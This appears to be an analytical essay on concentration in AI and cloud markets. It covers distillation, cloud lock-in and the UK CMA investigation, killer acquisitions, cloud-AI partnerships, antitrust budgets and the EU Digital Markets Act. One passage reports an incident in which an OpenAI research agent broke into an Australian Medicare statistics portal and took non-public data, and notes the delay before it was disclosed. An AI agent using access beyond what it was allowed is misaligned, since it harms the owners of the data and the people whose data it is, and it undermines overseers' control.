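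The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that open models threaten the leading companies as much as they seem to. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), he notes that these companies' own models are also becoming cheaper at every level of performance. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, is made by OpenAI. This is a good reason to expect the leading companies to keep many of their customers. Monopoly prices are less of a concern, because a company that has to match a cheap rival's prices has little power to overcharge, even if the rival sells almost nothing.

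Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, makes it even easier to follow the leading developers. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $20,000 at $10 per million tokens, and a hundred million would cost $2 million. The developer still needs a reasonably good model to start with and computing power for the extra training, but it avoids much of the expense of discovering what a good answer looks like.

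The method needs a stronger model to copy, so it is better for catching up with the leading developers than for overtaking them. Those developers can also forbid it in their contracts, block suspicious accounts and hide the model's reasoning. Stopping it completely would raise the cost of entry, but if they could not stop it at all, they would have less reason to spend billions on an advance that others could copy for a few million.

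### Whether concentration slows innovation

The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey argues in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025) that centralisation slows the discovery of new methods. He says large organisations are good at refining known technology, but when nobody knows what will work, many independent firms should try different things. The Soviet Union did well in the early space race but missed the computer revolution. Japanese firms devoted about two-thirds of their research to improving processes, and fell behind when the important advances moved to software. In the United States, antitrust action against IBM and AT&T opened markets to the new companies that built the software and internet industries.

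Frey sees the same danger in AI. Language models grew 10,000-fold between 2019 and 2024 but scored only about 5% on ARC, a reasoning benchmark, while a leaner method that searches through possible programs scored over 20%. Frey wants governments to limit noncompete agreements and to prevent established firms from lobbying for rules that keep newcomers out.

The Soviet and Japanese examples are only loosely relevant, because a state or a network of allied companies coordinating an industry is different from a few firms competing for customers. The American cases are closer, but Frey's market figures look out of date. The 70% share Frey gives Microsoft and OpenAI is almost exactly their share at the end of 2023 in Korinek and Vipra's data, and by 2025 Menlo Ventures put OpenAI's share of business spending at 27%.

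AI models have also kept improving. The leading score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year. This supports Frey's view that new ideas matter more than size alone. But the first reasoning model came from OpenAI, then the largest independent developer, which is some evidence against the claim that concentration stifles new ideas.

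The economist Joseph Schumpeter made the classic case for large firms in the 1940s, arguing that those with some monopoly power can better afford risky research. His argument is strongest where each experiment costs billions, because ten independent laboratories might each pay for the same training run, and weaker where a cheap experiment can reveal a better method. DeepSeek, which Frey cites as an innovative Chinese firm without strong political connections, was within 79 points of the leader on Arena in March 2026, a gap that implies winning about 39% of direct comparisons.

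## Cloud lock-in, acquisitions and partnerships

Network effects and low average costs favour large firms even if they don't try to exclude rivals. But many also work to protect their position. Cloud companies make it costly for customers to leave, technology companies buy potential competitors, and both cloud and chip companies invest in the AI developers they supply. These practices matter for Huws's argument because a government can forbid a contract term or a takeover, but not economies of scale.

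### What keeps cloud customers from leaving

Cloud providers usually let customers bring data in for free and charge by the gigabyte to take it out. At 7p a gigabyte, a company with 100 terabytes of records would pay an egress fee of £7,000 to move everything once. A company that splits its work between two clouds could pay a fee each time data passes between them.

Discounts can also discourage customers from switching providers. Suppose a company buys services with a list price of £1 million a year and gets 10% off as long as it commits to that much, so it pays £900,000. If it moves £200,000 of this work to a rival, it loses the discount and pays £800,000 for the rest. The company is then worse off unless the rival charges £100,000 or less, half the list price, for the work it takes over.

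Other barriers are technical. An application that relies on one provider's own database or security tools needs rewriting before it can run elsewhere, and staff who know one cloud have to learn another. A provider that also sells essential software can charge more for it on other companies' clouds. If Microsoft charges Amazon £100 for software that costs customers of Microsoft's own cloud, Azure, £80, Amazon has to lose at least £20 on the software to match Azure's price.

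### The UK investigation

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began investigating all of these practices in October 2023. According to its *Summary of final decision* (2025), customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, and spending had grown by nearly 30% a year since 2020. The CMA found that, across the UK and the European Economic Area, Microsoft and Amazon each had 30% to 40% of the market for infrastructure (raw processing, storage and networking). In platform services (ready-made tools for building and running applications), Microsoft had 20% to 30% and Amazon 10% to 20%. Google had 5% to 10% of both markets.

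These ranges put the HHI for infrastructure between 1,825 and about 3,400, which is above the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. The HHI for the worldwide cloud market is below that threshold, though it covers a wider set of services. Microsoft and Amazon had also earned returns well above their cost of capital for years, which is better evidence of monopoly power than their market shares.

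Fewer than 1% of cloud customers change provider each year. They may be locked in, but they may also be content or have never tried anything else. In the search experiment, hardly any Google users chose Bing when researchers made them choose, although changing a browser's search engine is free. The low switching rate doesn't establish lock-in on its own, so the CMA had to show that leaving was costly.

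Low spending on egress fees might mean that the fees are low or that they are high enough to stop customers from moving, so the CMA's *Appendix M* estimates the fees for moving all of a customer's data out. It multiplies the amount of data each UK customer stored by the list price of moving it once, then spreads the bill over a typical three-year contract. For the average customer of each large provider, the cost was below 5% of annual cloud spending in each of the three years. The smallest customers faced the highest fees relative to their spending, and a few customers would have paid more than 10% a year.

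The calculation may overstate the burden because it ignores negotiated discounts, or understate it because it compares the fee with a customer's total cloud spending, when the fee matters mainly for data-heavy work. Oracle told the CMA that percentages also hide the "sticker shock" of a bill for, say, $10 million. Even so, a cost of less than 5% of spending is probably too small to explain why nearly everyone stays. Hogg and Bulla (2026), in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, argue that abolishing egress fees would do little for competition and that lawmakers should target the way large providers bundle their products.

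The technical barriers look more serious. The French provider OVHcloud told the CMA that they were the most important obstacle to switching because they take so much work to overcome. The CMA found, however, that rivals could compete profitably against committed-spend discounts in their current form, so real agreements probably restrict competition less than the example above. It reached a similar conclusion about the free credits that large providers give to new customers, but warned that these could become a problem if they grew.

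Microsoft's software licences were a clearer case. The CMA found that Amazon and Google sometimes paid Microsoft more for its software than Microsoft charged some of its own cloud customers. Customers usually could not transfer their existing licences to Amazon or Google. The products included Windows Server and the SQL Server database, which many businesses are unwilling or unable to replace. Customers used some of these products far more on Azure than on rival clouds, and the CMA attributed at least part of that difference to the licences.

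The CMA calculated that UK customers would lose about £500 million a year if cloud prices were 5% above the competitive level. The 5% was an illustration, and the CMA did not estimate how much customers overpay.

Lock-in better explains why Microsoft and Amazon stay large than how they became large. Their shares can still shift because the market is growing by nearly 30% a year, which gives providers plenty of new spending to compete for. Since 2020, Amazon's share of cloud infrastructure has fallen while Microsoft's has risen.

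### What happened after the investigation

The investigators recommended that the CMA's board consider giving Microsoft and Amazon "strategic market status" in cloud services. A 2024 law lets the CMA write and enforce rules for firms with this status. In March 2026 the board decided not to open cloud investigations for the time being. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) lists the voluntary steps that Microsoft and Amazon had offered instead. UK customers who switch would pay no egress fees for at least 180 days, even if they moved only one service, and companies using several clouds would pay lower fees for transfers between them. Both firms also agreed to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's. Microsoft had made no material progress on licensing, so the board decided to investigate its business software.

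The CMA defended voluntary steps as faster than formal rules but kept the option of imposing rules later. Kirkwood (2026), in *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules*, quotes the non-profit The Balanced Economy, which thinks such promises tend to be "overly general and difficult to enforce". Several of the companies' promises repeated duties they already had under the EU's Data Act. The CMA's chair, Doug Gurr, had worked for Amazon and took no part in the decision.

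Six months later, the CMA agreed that the promises were not enough, even though both companies had cut their switching fees (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud switching*). On the same day, the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) set out a plan to give Microsoft strategic market status in business software, with a final decision due by 13 February 2027. The plan covers Windows, office programs, security software, server operating systems and databases (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*). The CMA is also looking at whether makers of other AI assistants can compete fairly with Microsoft's Copilot.

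The EU went further on cloud services when the European Commission designated Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds as "gatekeepers" under its Digital Markets Act on 8 December 2026 (Kirkwood 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud Markets*). Neither cloud met the law's usual numerical tests, which count users, so the Commission relied on a year-long investigation. It found that proprietary technical features made switching difficult and that investment in AI was adding to the problem. The companies have six months to comply with duties such as letting customers move their data continuously and in real time, or the Commission can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

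The British and European authorities had examined the same two companies and found similar problems. The CMA had the legal power to begin designating them, and its investigators had recommended that it consider doing so. Its milder response in March was therefore a regulatory choice, although Kirkwood also describes government pressure on the CMA to support economic growth.

### Killer acquisitions

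In a killer acquisition, a company buys a potential competitor to shut down its product. Suppose a drug company earns £100 million from a medicine, and a start-up needs £20 million to finish a competing one. If the start-up succeeds, each company will earn £50 million. The start-up would gain £30 million after costs and the older company would lose £50 million, so both are better off if the older company buys the start-up for £40 million. Selling both medicines would bring the older company only £110 million in total, so it abandons the new medicine rather than spend £20 million to earn an extra £10 million.

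*Killer Acquisitions* (2021), by the economists Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma, examines more than 16,000 drug projects for cases where a company bought a potential competitor to shut down its project. Buyers were less likely to continue developing a drug if it overlapped with one they already sold, especially if they faced little competition. The paper estimates that between 5.3% and 7.4% of the acquisitions in its sample were killer acquisitions. These purchases were unusually common just below the size at which companies had to notify the American authorities.

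Axel Gautier and Joe Lamesch found much less evidence of killer acquisitions in technology. *Mergers in the Digital Economy* (2021) examines 175 companies that Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft bought between 2015 and 2017. The buyers closed most of the products, but Gautier and Lamesch concluded that they mainly wanted the technology and staff for their own services, and that only one purchase might have been a killer acquisition. Closures are harder to interpret in software than in medicine, because a drug project has a public record of trials, while a software feature can reappear under another name.

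Buying a company to use its technology can still reduce competition if the buyer would otherwise have built its own. The economists Cristina Caffarra, Gregory Crawford and Tommaso Valletti call this a "reverse killer acquisition", because the buyer drops its own project. Facebook, for example, was working on its own photo app when it agreed to buy Instagram in 2012. The loss is hard to prove, since nobody can observe the product the buyer would have made.

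Researchers also disagree about how these purchases affect other start-ups. Sai Krishna Kamepalli, Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales, in *Kill Zone* (2020), found that venture capital investment in similar companies fell by more than 40% in the three years after large acquisitions by Facebook and Google. They suggest that early users hesitate to adopt a new product if they expect the dominant platform to buy it and absorb its features. Tiago Prado and Johannes Bauer studied nearly 400 purchases of start-ups by the five largest technology companies between 2010 and 2020 and found a temporary rise in venture funding. The different samples may partly explain the disagreement. Investors learn from a purchase for a few million that they can sell, but they may take a very large one as a sign that the dominant firm has taken over the field.

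### Hiring deals

A company can get many of the benefits of a takeover by hiring a start-up's leading staff and licensing its technology. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the employees of the chatbot maker Inflection AI, and reportedly paid the company about $650 million. That August, Google hired the founders of Character.AI in a licensing deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. In July 2025 Google paid about $2.4 billion to license technology from the coding company Windsurf and hire some of its leaders, and another firm bought the rest of the company. In December 2025 Nvidia made a similar deal with the chip designer Groq, reportedly for $20 billion.

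Competition officials can sometimes treat the hiring of a company's team as a merger. The CMA decided in September 2024 that Microsoft had in effect acquired a business from Inflection, because the team and its know-how had moved together. It cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. By the same reasoning, such a deal would be more worrying if the company losing its staff were a serious rival or might soon become one.

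### Partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers

The FTC required companies to provide documents for a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), lists publicly reported investments of $13.75 billion by Microsoft, $8 billion by Amazon and $2.55 billion by Google. The staff made no finding that anyone had broken the law.

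The cloud companies received shares, rights to some of the developers' revenue and, in some cases, board seats, consultation rights or exclusive terms. The developers received cheaper computing but had to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud. FTC staff call this "circular spending" and note that it may reduce the investor's potential losses. Partners could place engineers in each other's companies, and some planned to design chips together.

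FTC staff were concerned that cloud companies might restrict the supply of computing to developers that compete with their partners. They also worried that contracts and technical differences might make it harder for the partners to change clouds, and that the cloud companies could see confidential information about their partners' models, finances and customers. Since Microsoft, Amazon and Google all develop AI models too, they could use that information to compete against the companies they had funded.

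Some of the exclusive terms have since loosened. Under an agreement announced in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI and gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services in return. Court filings earlier that year showed that Google owned about 14% of Anthropic, without voting rights or a board seat. Anthropic still relied heavily on Amazon's cloud, but in October 2025 it also agreed to use up to a million of Google's chips.

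By late 2025, each developer had more suppliers to choose from but had also committed to spend much more with them. A long spending commitment can lock in a customer about as well as an exclusivity clause if it takes up most of the customer's budget.

### Following the money through one deal

Chip companies finance their customers too. In October 2025 AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each. OpenAI gains that right in stages, as it installs AMD's chips and AMD's share price rises. Nvidia has invested in the cloud company CoreWeave and promised to pay for capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell. A supplier with high margins can afford this because much of the money it gives a customer comes back as profit on sales.

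In November 2025, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic announced a deal in which Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, which would run it on Nvidia's chips.

| Step | What changes hands | What the companies record |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Up to $15 billion in cash goes to Anthropic for shares | Microsoft and Nvidia record the shares as assets, so their profits do not fall |
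| Contract | Nothing yet | Microsoft adds $30 billion to its backlog of signed orders |
| Chips | Microsoft pays Nvidia for equipment | Nvidia records revenue; Microsoft spreads the cost over several years |
| Computing | Anthropic pays Microsoft as it uses Azure | Microsoft records revenue; Anthropic records an expense |

Circular spending reduces the investor's risk. If Anthropic spent Microsoft's whole $5 billion investment on Azure, and the service cost Microsoft $3 billion to provide, Microsoft would get its $5 billion back as revenue and hold $5 billion of shares for a net outlay of $3 billion. If Anthropic then failed, Microsoft would lose $3 billion instead of $5 billion.

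The arrangement also makes sales look stronger. If Anthropic spent the $5 billion over a single year, it would add $1.25 billion a quarter to Microsoft's cloud revenue, or about 0.7% of the worldwide cloud market in the third quarter of 2026. The effect on market shares is modest, but investors may mistake sales for independent demand when the supplier has funded them itself.

But the two investors put in no more than $15 billion, so at least half of the $30 billion has to come from elsewhere. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's quarterly sales exceeded $15 billion, so it has customers who do not depend on Microsoft's or Nvidia's money. Circular finance is a bigger danger when a developer has little revenue, because its purchases could stop as soon as its suppliers stopped investing.

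### Rikap's theory of intellectual monopoly

Cecilia Rikap, an economist at University College London, thinks ownership stakes understate how much the largest technology companies control. In *Capitalism, Power and Innovation* (2021), she describes "intellectual monopolies", firms that repeatedly turn knowledge, including knowledge others helped produce, into private assets. A patent gives its owner a temporary monopoly over one invention, but an intellectual monopoly lasts longer because the income from one round of innovation pays for the next.

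A leading company divides a research problem into parts and shares them among universities, start-ups and open-source programmers. Each contributor understands its own part, but the company has the data, computing power and engineers to combine the parts, and it keeps the result through patents or secrecy. Rikap and the economist Bengt-Åke Lundvall tested this in *The Digital Innovation Race* (2021) by comparing the publications and patents of large technology companies. The companies' researchers wrote many papers with outside scientists, but the companies shared ownership of very few of their patents.

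Rikap's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* (2024) applies the theory to AI, arguing that cloud companies can steer developers without buying them, through investment, computing and access to customers. In the FTC's account of the partnerships, which fits this argument well, a cloud company with a minority stake could learn how a partner's models performed, help to design the chips they ran on and put the models into its own products.

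The evidence on patents is less convincing. Anyone can read a joint paper, and a university may not have wanted a patent, so a low rate of shared patent ownership does not prove that the company took something from its partners. Knowledge also flows out of large companies. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build products that later challenged Google. The cloud companies also have not kept OpenAI and Anthropic from buying from rival providers.

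Rikap's account also fits poorly with the idea that weak governments explain concentration. Patents and trade secrets are valuable only if courts enforce them, so an intellectual monopoly needs a government strong enough to protect its property. Huws similarly describes established companies defending themselves with intellectual property.

### The case that partnerships fund new competitors

Defenders of the partnerships point out that the entrants needed more money than ordinary investors were providing. The FTC's staff report cites a forecast by EY, an accounting firm, that venture capital would put $12 billion into generative AI worldwide in 2024. Microsoft's publicly reported investment in OpenAI alone was larger, though it was spread over several years. Without money from cloud companies, OpenAI and Anthropic might have grown more slowly or sold themselves outright, and Google would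 have faced weaker competition.

Some officials doubted the warnings too. According to the law firm Troutman (2025), FTC commissioner Andrew Ferguson, joined by Melissa Holyoak, agreed with the staff report only in part. The CMA examined all three partnerships in 2024 and 2025 and concluded that none qualified for a full merger investigation. It accepted that Microsoft could influence OpenAI but did not think Microsoft controlled it.

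The defence is persuasive for the developers that received the money, but less so for a developer without a cloud partner, which had to compete for the same scarce chips at higher prices. An investor can also buy shares without demanding exclusivity or seeing a partner's confidential data, so a regulator could restrict those terms and still allow the investment, though cloud companies might then invest less. Since its share sale, Anthropic no longer depends on cloud companies in the same way, but a new developer today would still face the choice that OpenAI and Anthropic faced in 2023.

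## Whether governments lost the capacity to regulate

A regulator that wants to change the terms of a partnership between a cloud company and an AI developer needs lawyers, evidence and enough authority to enforce its order. Huws thought governments had been losing such power over large companies since the 1970s. Budgets, laws and enforcement records can be used to test this, but a decline could be absolute or relative. In an absolute decline, an agency has less money, fewer staff or weaker powers than before. In a relative decline, it falls behind the economy or the companies it oversees, even if it grows.

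### Money and staff

The longest records are American. The Department of Justice's *Appropriation Figures for the Antitrust Division* go back to 1903, and the FTC publishes its funding and staff numbers from 1979. The table shows the two agencies' combined funding, adjusted using consumer prices and US GDP.

| Year | FTC staff | Funding of both agencies | In 2024 prices | Per $1 million of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
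| 1979 | 1,746 | $103 million | $443 million | $39.0 |
| 1989 | 894 | $111 million | $281 million | $19.7 |
| 2000 | 985 | $235 million | $428 million | $22.9 |
| 2010 | 1,136 | $455 million | $655 million | $30.2 |
| 2018 | 1,102 | $471 million | $588 million | $22.8 |
| 2024 | 1,292 | $659 million | $659 million | $22.5 |

The antitrust agencies' resources fell in absolute terms in the 1980s. The FTC lost almost half its staff in ten years, and the Antitrust Division's funding stayed between $42 million and $45 million from 1980 to 1989 while prices rose by about half. Since then, the agencies' resources have mostly declined only relative to the economy. In 2024 the two agencies had about 50% more funding than in 1979 after inflation, but 42% less relative to GDP.

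The result depends on the price index. Kades (2019), in *The state of U.S. federal antitrust enforcement*, adjusted the same budgets for the price of legal services, since agencies mainly buy legal work, and found that they fell 18% between 2010 and 2018. With an index of government purchases, they fell only 7%. The table also overstates what the agencies spend on competition, because the FTC protects consumers from fraud as well. The FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* assigns 600 of the agency's 1,183 posts to competition.

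These dates only partly fit Huws's account. She places the start of governments' decline in the mid-1970s, but the Antitrust Division's funding nearly tripled between 1973 and 1979, from $12.8 million to $37.5 million, a rise of about 80% after inflation. The cuts came in the 1980s. Her argument covers much more than competition policy, so one country's antitrust budget cannot refute it, but the budget does show that American competition enforcement was still getting stronger after she says governments had begun to decline.

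Funding has dropped again since 2024. Congress gave the FTC $383.6 million for 2026, about 10% less than the year before, and the agency's staff had already fallen to 1,225 in 2025, according to the FTC's updated figures. The two agencies' combined budget for 2026 was about $629 million, which is what Nvidia's data centre business takes in over roughly thirteen hours.

It is unclear how fast an agency needs to grow to keep up. Kades compares the agency to a police force, which would need many more officers if its city doubled in size, though not necessarily twice as many. Examining a merger between two companies worth $100 billion doesn't take a hundred times as many lawyers as examining one between companies worth $1 billion. But the larger companies can afford to fight longer in court, and the agency has to match them.

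The agencies' workload has grown. Kades found that companies notified them of almost 80% more mergers in 2017 than in 2010, while the number that the agencies challenged or changed stayed around 40 a year. The two agencies' cases over other conduct, such as monopolisation or agreements that shut out rivals, fell from an average of 10.8 a year in 1999–2008 to 7.5 in 2009–2018. Both trends could be explained by overstretched staff, officials who saw less to object to, or companies that had learned which deals to avoid. Debbie Feinstein, a former head of the FTC's competition bureau, said she would have spent extra money on economic studies rather than on more cases.

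Congress could also have ended the shortage cheaply. Merging companies pay a fee when they notify the authorities, and the Antitrust Division expected its 2026 fees to exceed its budget by $132.9 million. Steptoe's *Antitrust Lawyer Migrations* reports that the Division has won the right to keep such surpluses, and that a House subcommittee has proposed a record $313 million for the Division. Any shortage that remains while fees exceed the budget is therefore Congress's choice.

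Outside the United States, recent figures mostly show competition authorities growing. The OECD found that the average authority's competition staff rose from 123 in 2015–17 to 145 in 2022–24. Over the decade, real budgets fell in only 7% of the jurisdictions with usable figures. Budgets varied more from year to year, and the OECD's previous report, OECD (2025), counted 25 jurisdictions that cut them in real terms during 2023 alone. Some of the growth also comes from young authorities that started with very few people, and the data begin too late to cover the 1980s or 1990s.

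Competition authorities have added staff, but Ferrari and Crofts (2025) report from the same OECD data that these authorities prosecuted fewer antitrust cases over the decade while reviewing more mergers. The OECD's secretary-general suggested that companies might be behaving better or that cases had become more complex.

The British regulator, the CMA, is small but well funded by American standards. It puts its costs at £133.6 million a year, about £46 for each £1 million of UK GDP, which is roughly twice the American ratio. It estimates that its work saves consumers £3.3 billion a year, nearly 25 times what it spends. The CMA may be overstating its own usefulness, but the savings would exceed its costs even if the true figure were much lower.

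### Taxes and rules across borders

A company can move its profits between countries more easily than its customers. Suppose a software company sells £100 million of services in Britain and spends £40 million there. It would owe 25% tax on its £60 million profit, or £15 million. If its British subsidiary pays £50 million to use software owned by a sister company abroad, the British profit falls to £10 million and the tax to £2.5 million. The sister company pays 15% tax on its £50 million, so the group's total bill falls by a third to £10 million, while Britain's tax revenue from the group falls by five-sixths.

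Governments have responded by taxing sales, which are harder to relocate than profits. Since 2020, Britain has charged large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces a 2% digital services tax on their sales, wherever they book their profits.

The bigger obstacle to these taxes lately has been the American government. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its 3% digital services tax, and two days later Canada dropped the tax. Canada had the legal power and the officials to collect it, but had more to lose from a trade dispute with its largest customer. The same month, the G7 governments agreed to exempt American multinationals from parts of the 15% global minimum tax. Britain has kept its digital services tax.

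Competition law is less exposed to profit shifting, because regulators can base fines on worldwide turnover, but it is just as exposed to trade pressure. In February 2025 the White House named the EU's digital rules as a threat to American commercial interests. Its main target was the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's law on gatekeepers. Küsters (2026), in *Making Enforcement Negotiable?*, used a database of official documents to test whether the European Commission then eased enforcement. Formal enforcement decisions fell by 37%, from 1.34 a month in the ten and a half months before Trump's inauguration to 0.85 a month in the sixteen and a half months after it, while press releases rose by 42%.

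Both rates work out at about 14 decisions, the second over a longer period, so a gap of this size could easily be chance. Küsters accepts that the pattern doesn't prove political interference and could reflect the law's maturing or a shortage of staff. His more specific evidence is a press report that commissioners held back an already prepared fine on Google after American diplomatic pressure. The fine came a few weeks after his paper, so the pressure, if it had any effect, only delayed it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty*, reports that the Commission imposed it in July 2026 because Google had favoured its own services in search and restricted developers in its app store.

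### What governments can find out

Regulators depend on companies for much of what they know, and that information can reach them slowly, as an incident in Australia shows. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

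| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after reviewing billions of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox where the public can report security flaws | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, find the email in a daily check | 84 |
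| 15 September | They confirm the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute have been told | 92 |

OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. It took up to eight weeks to notice what its agent had done, then about four more to tell anyone. In its email, OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent had reached patient records. The government added another nine days, and its monitoring had missed the break-in. Better security at Services Australia might have caught the agent in June, without any new law on AI. The government now plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

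This was a security failure and is not direct evidence about monopoly, but competition authorities also depend on disclosure. Governments addressed this problem by requiring companies to report planned mergers in advance, and the United States later ran something close to an experiment in removing that duty.

### When small mergers no longer needed reporting

Since 1976 the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act has required companies to notify the American authorities of planned mergers above a certain size and wait while officials review them. In 2001 an amendment raised the minimum from $15 million to $50 million. Smaller mergers that harmed competition remained illegal, but companies no longer had to report them. The number of reported deals fell from 4,926 in the 2000 financial year to 1,187 in 2002, although some of that drop came from the collapse of the dot-com boom.

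*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann 2019) uses difference-in-differences to separate the amendment's effect from other changes around 2001. This method compares the change among newly exempt deals with the change among deals that still had to be reported. Suppose, using invented numbers, that competitors made 100 small mergers a year before the amendment and 130 after it, while the number of large ones fell from 100 to 90. The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend if the law had not changed, so small mergers would also have fallen to about 90. The estimated effect is therefore 40 extra mergers a year rather than 30.

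Wollmann found that investigations of newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors in that group rose sharply. Nearly all of the rise came from companies responding to the lack of scrutiny. The study indicates that merger review works mainly by deterring companies from proposing deals, so it can make a difference even though few mergers end up in court.

The study doesn't measure what happened to prices, as Stapp (2019) objects in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*. The objection is fair because many small mergers could be harmless or even save money. Later research on kidney dialysis clinics addresses this objection for one industry. Patients need treatment several times a week, so they use a clinic nearby, and a small purchase can create a local monopoly. According to Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with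 Merger*, unreported dialysis mergers almost entirely escaped enforcement and made care worse. Requiring companies to report all of them between 1996 and 2017 would have produced about $2 billion in benefits and cost $10 million.

Wollmann's study is the best evidence that weaker oversight causes consolidation, and Huws's account needs such evidence but doesn't supply it. The study helps less in explaining the largest technology companies. Facebook notified the FTC before buying Instagram in 2012, and the FTC reviewed and allowed the deal. The exemption may matter more for the hundreds of smaller purchases that made up most of the technology companies' deals. ProMarket's *Antitrust Deregulation Is Undermining Innovation* (2023) notes that the FTC had to issue special orders to make the companies disclose them. Those orders revealed more than 600 unreported deals by five companies between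 2010 and 2019.

Congress chose to pass the amendment, but regulators' limited capacity played a part. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021), the threshold exists because an agency with limited staff can't read every filing. The authorities also raise the threshold each year as the economy grows. ProMarket reports that several other countries relaxed their notification rules after the United States did, and that many show similar signs of unreported consolidation.

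### Governments as customers

Governments also buy from the companies they regulate. In 2022 the US Defense Department gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle a shared cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. When part of Amazon's cloud failed on 20 October 2025, the website of Britain's tax authority went down.

A government whose tax or defence systems depend on Microsoft or Amazon could hardly order the company to stop operating. The company can also argue that a costly rule would disrupt public services. But the usual penalties are fines and changes to contract terms, which leave the service running, and a government has some bargaining power as a large customer.

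The European Commission is both a customer and a regulator of Microsoft. In March 2024 the EU's data protection supervisor found that the Commission had broken privacy rules in the way it used Microsoft 365. The Commission kept the software but changed its arrangements, which the supervisor accepted in July 2025. Despite relying on Microsoft's office software, the Commission designated the company's cloud as a gatekeeper in December 2026. Smaller governments, with fewer technical staff and less business to offer, may find it harder to keep the roles of customer and regulator separate.

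### Lobbying and political pressure

The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl estimated in 2025 that the digital industry spent €151 million a year on EU lobbying, a third more than two years earlier. That is about what the UK's Competition and Markets Authority costs to run each year. The groups also counted the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, more than the number of members of the European Parliament. In the United States, Meta alone reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024.

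Lobbying spending shows how much companies want to influence governments, but it is weaker evidence of whether they succeed. The industry lobbied hard against the DMA, and the EU passed it anyway. Companies might also spend more because regulation has become a greater threat, so rising spending could be a sign of stronger governments. Lobbying can still win changes to details that few outsiders notice. Küsters suspects this happened in 2025, when a member of the European Parliament asked whether the DMA was delaying a translation feature in wireless headphones.

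The movement of staff from regulators to industry has similarly ambiguous effects. An official who hopes for a job at a technology company or its law firm has a reason to go easy on that company, but also a reason to build a reputation by winning difficult cases. It is more certain that agencies lose experience when officials leave. Steptoe describes both American antitrust agencies recruiting merger lawyers in 2026, when the Antitrust Division said its workload had stretched its staff and technology to their limits.

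In Britain the pressure came openly from ministers. In January 2025 the government replaced the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) with Doug Gurr, a former Amazon executive, and then formally instructed the agency to support economic growth. Wolters Kluwer's *CMA Charts a New Course for 2026/27* treats both as part of a wider transition at the agency. Cooley's *UK Competition and Consumer Regulator Sets Key Regulatory Priorities for 2026* (2026) observes that earlier plans had concentrated more on digital markets and complex mergers, and attributes the change partly to the government's instruction and partly to the CMA's new consumer protection powers. These changes did not reduce the agency's legal power to act against large platforms, which had just increased.

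### New powers over platforms

The strongest evidence against a general loss of capacity is that several governments have given themselves new powers over platforms since Huws was writing. The DMA's are the broadest. Under ordinary competition law, an authority has to define a market, show that a company dominates it and prove that particular conduct did harm, but the DMA removes most of these steps. A company normally becomes a gatekeeper if it is large enough and has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. It must then follow fixed duties, such as letting users choose their browser and not ranking its own services above rivals'. Whether Facebook competes with TikTok, the issue that defeated the FTC's case against Meta, would matter much less under these rules.

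By June 2026 the Commission had designated seven gatekeepers, six of them American, and 23 of their services. In its first review of the law, in April 2026, the Commission found that browser choice screens had shifted market shares and that messaging services had begun connecting to each other. The browser result is better than the search experiment would predict, although browsers and search engines may differ. The Commission also acknowledged that some companies had complied in ways that could delay or limit the law's effect.

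Penalties have been few and modest. By mid-May 2026 the Commission had opened seven investigations into breaches and fined two companies, Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million. It fined Google that July, bringing the total to €1.59 billion. The maximum fine for Google's parent company would be about $35 billion on its 2024 revenue, and Google's fine was around 3% of that. Older competition law still produces larger fines, such as the €2.95 billion fine on Google in 2025 over advertising technology, mentioned in Cleary Gottlieb's *EC Publishes 2025 Competition Policy Report*. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU competition chief promises more DMA and antitrust investigations*, reports that Teresa Ribera, the commissioner in charge, expects further cases on AI and cloud computing and may extend the new law's requirement that products work together to cover cloud services.

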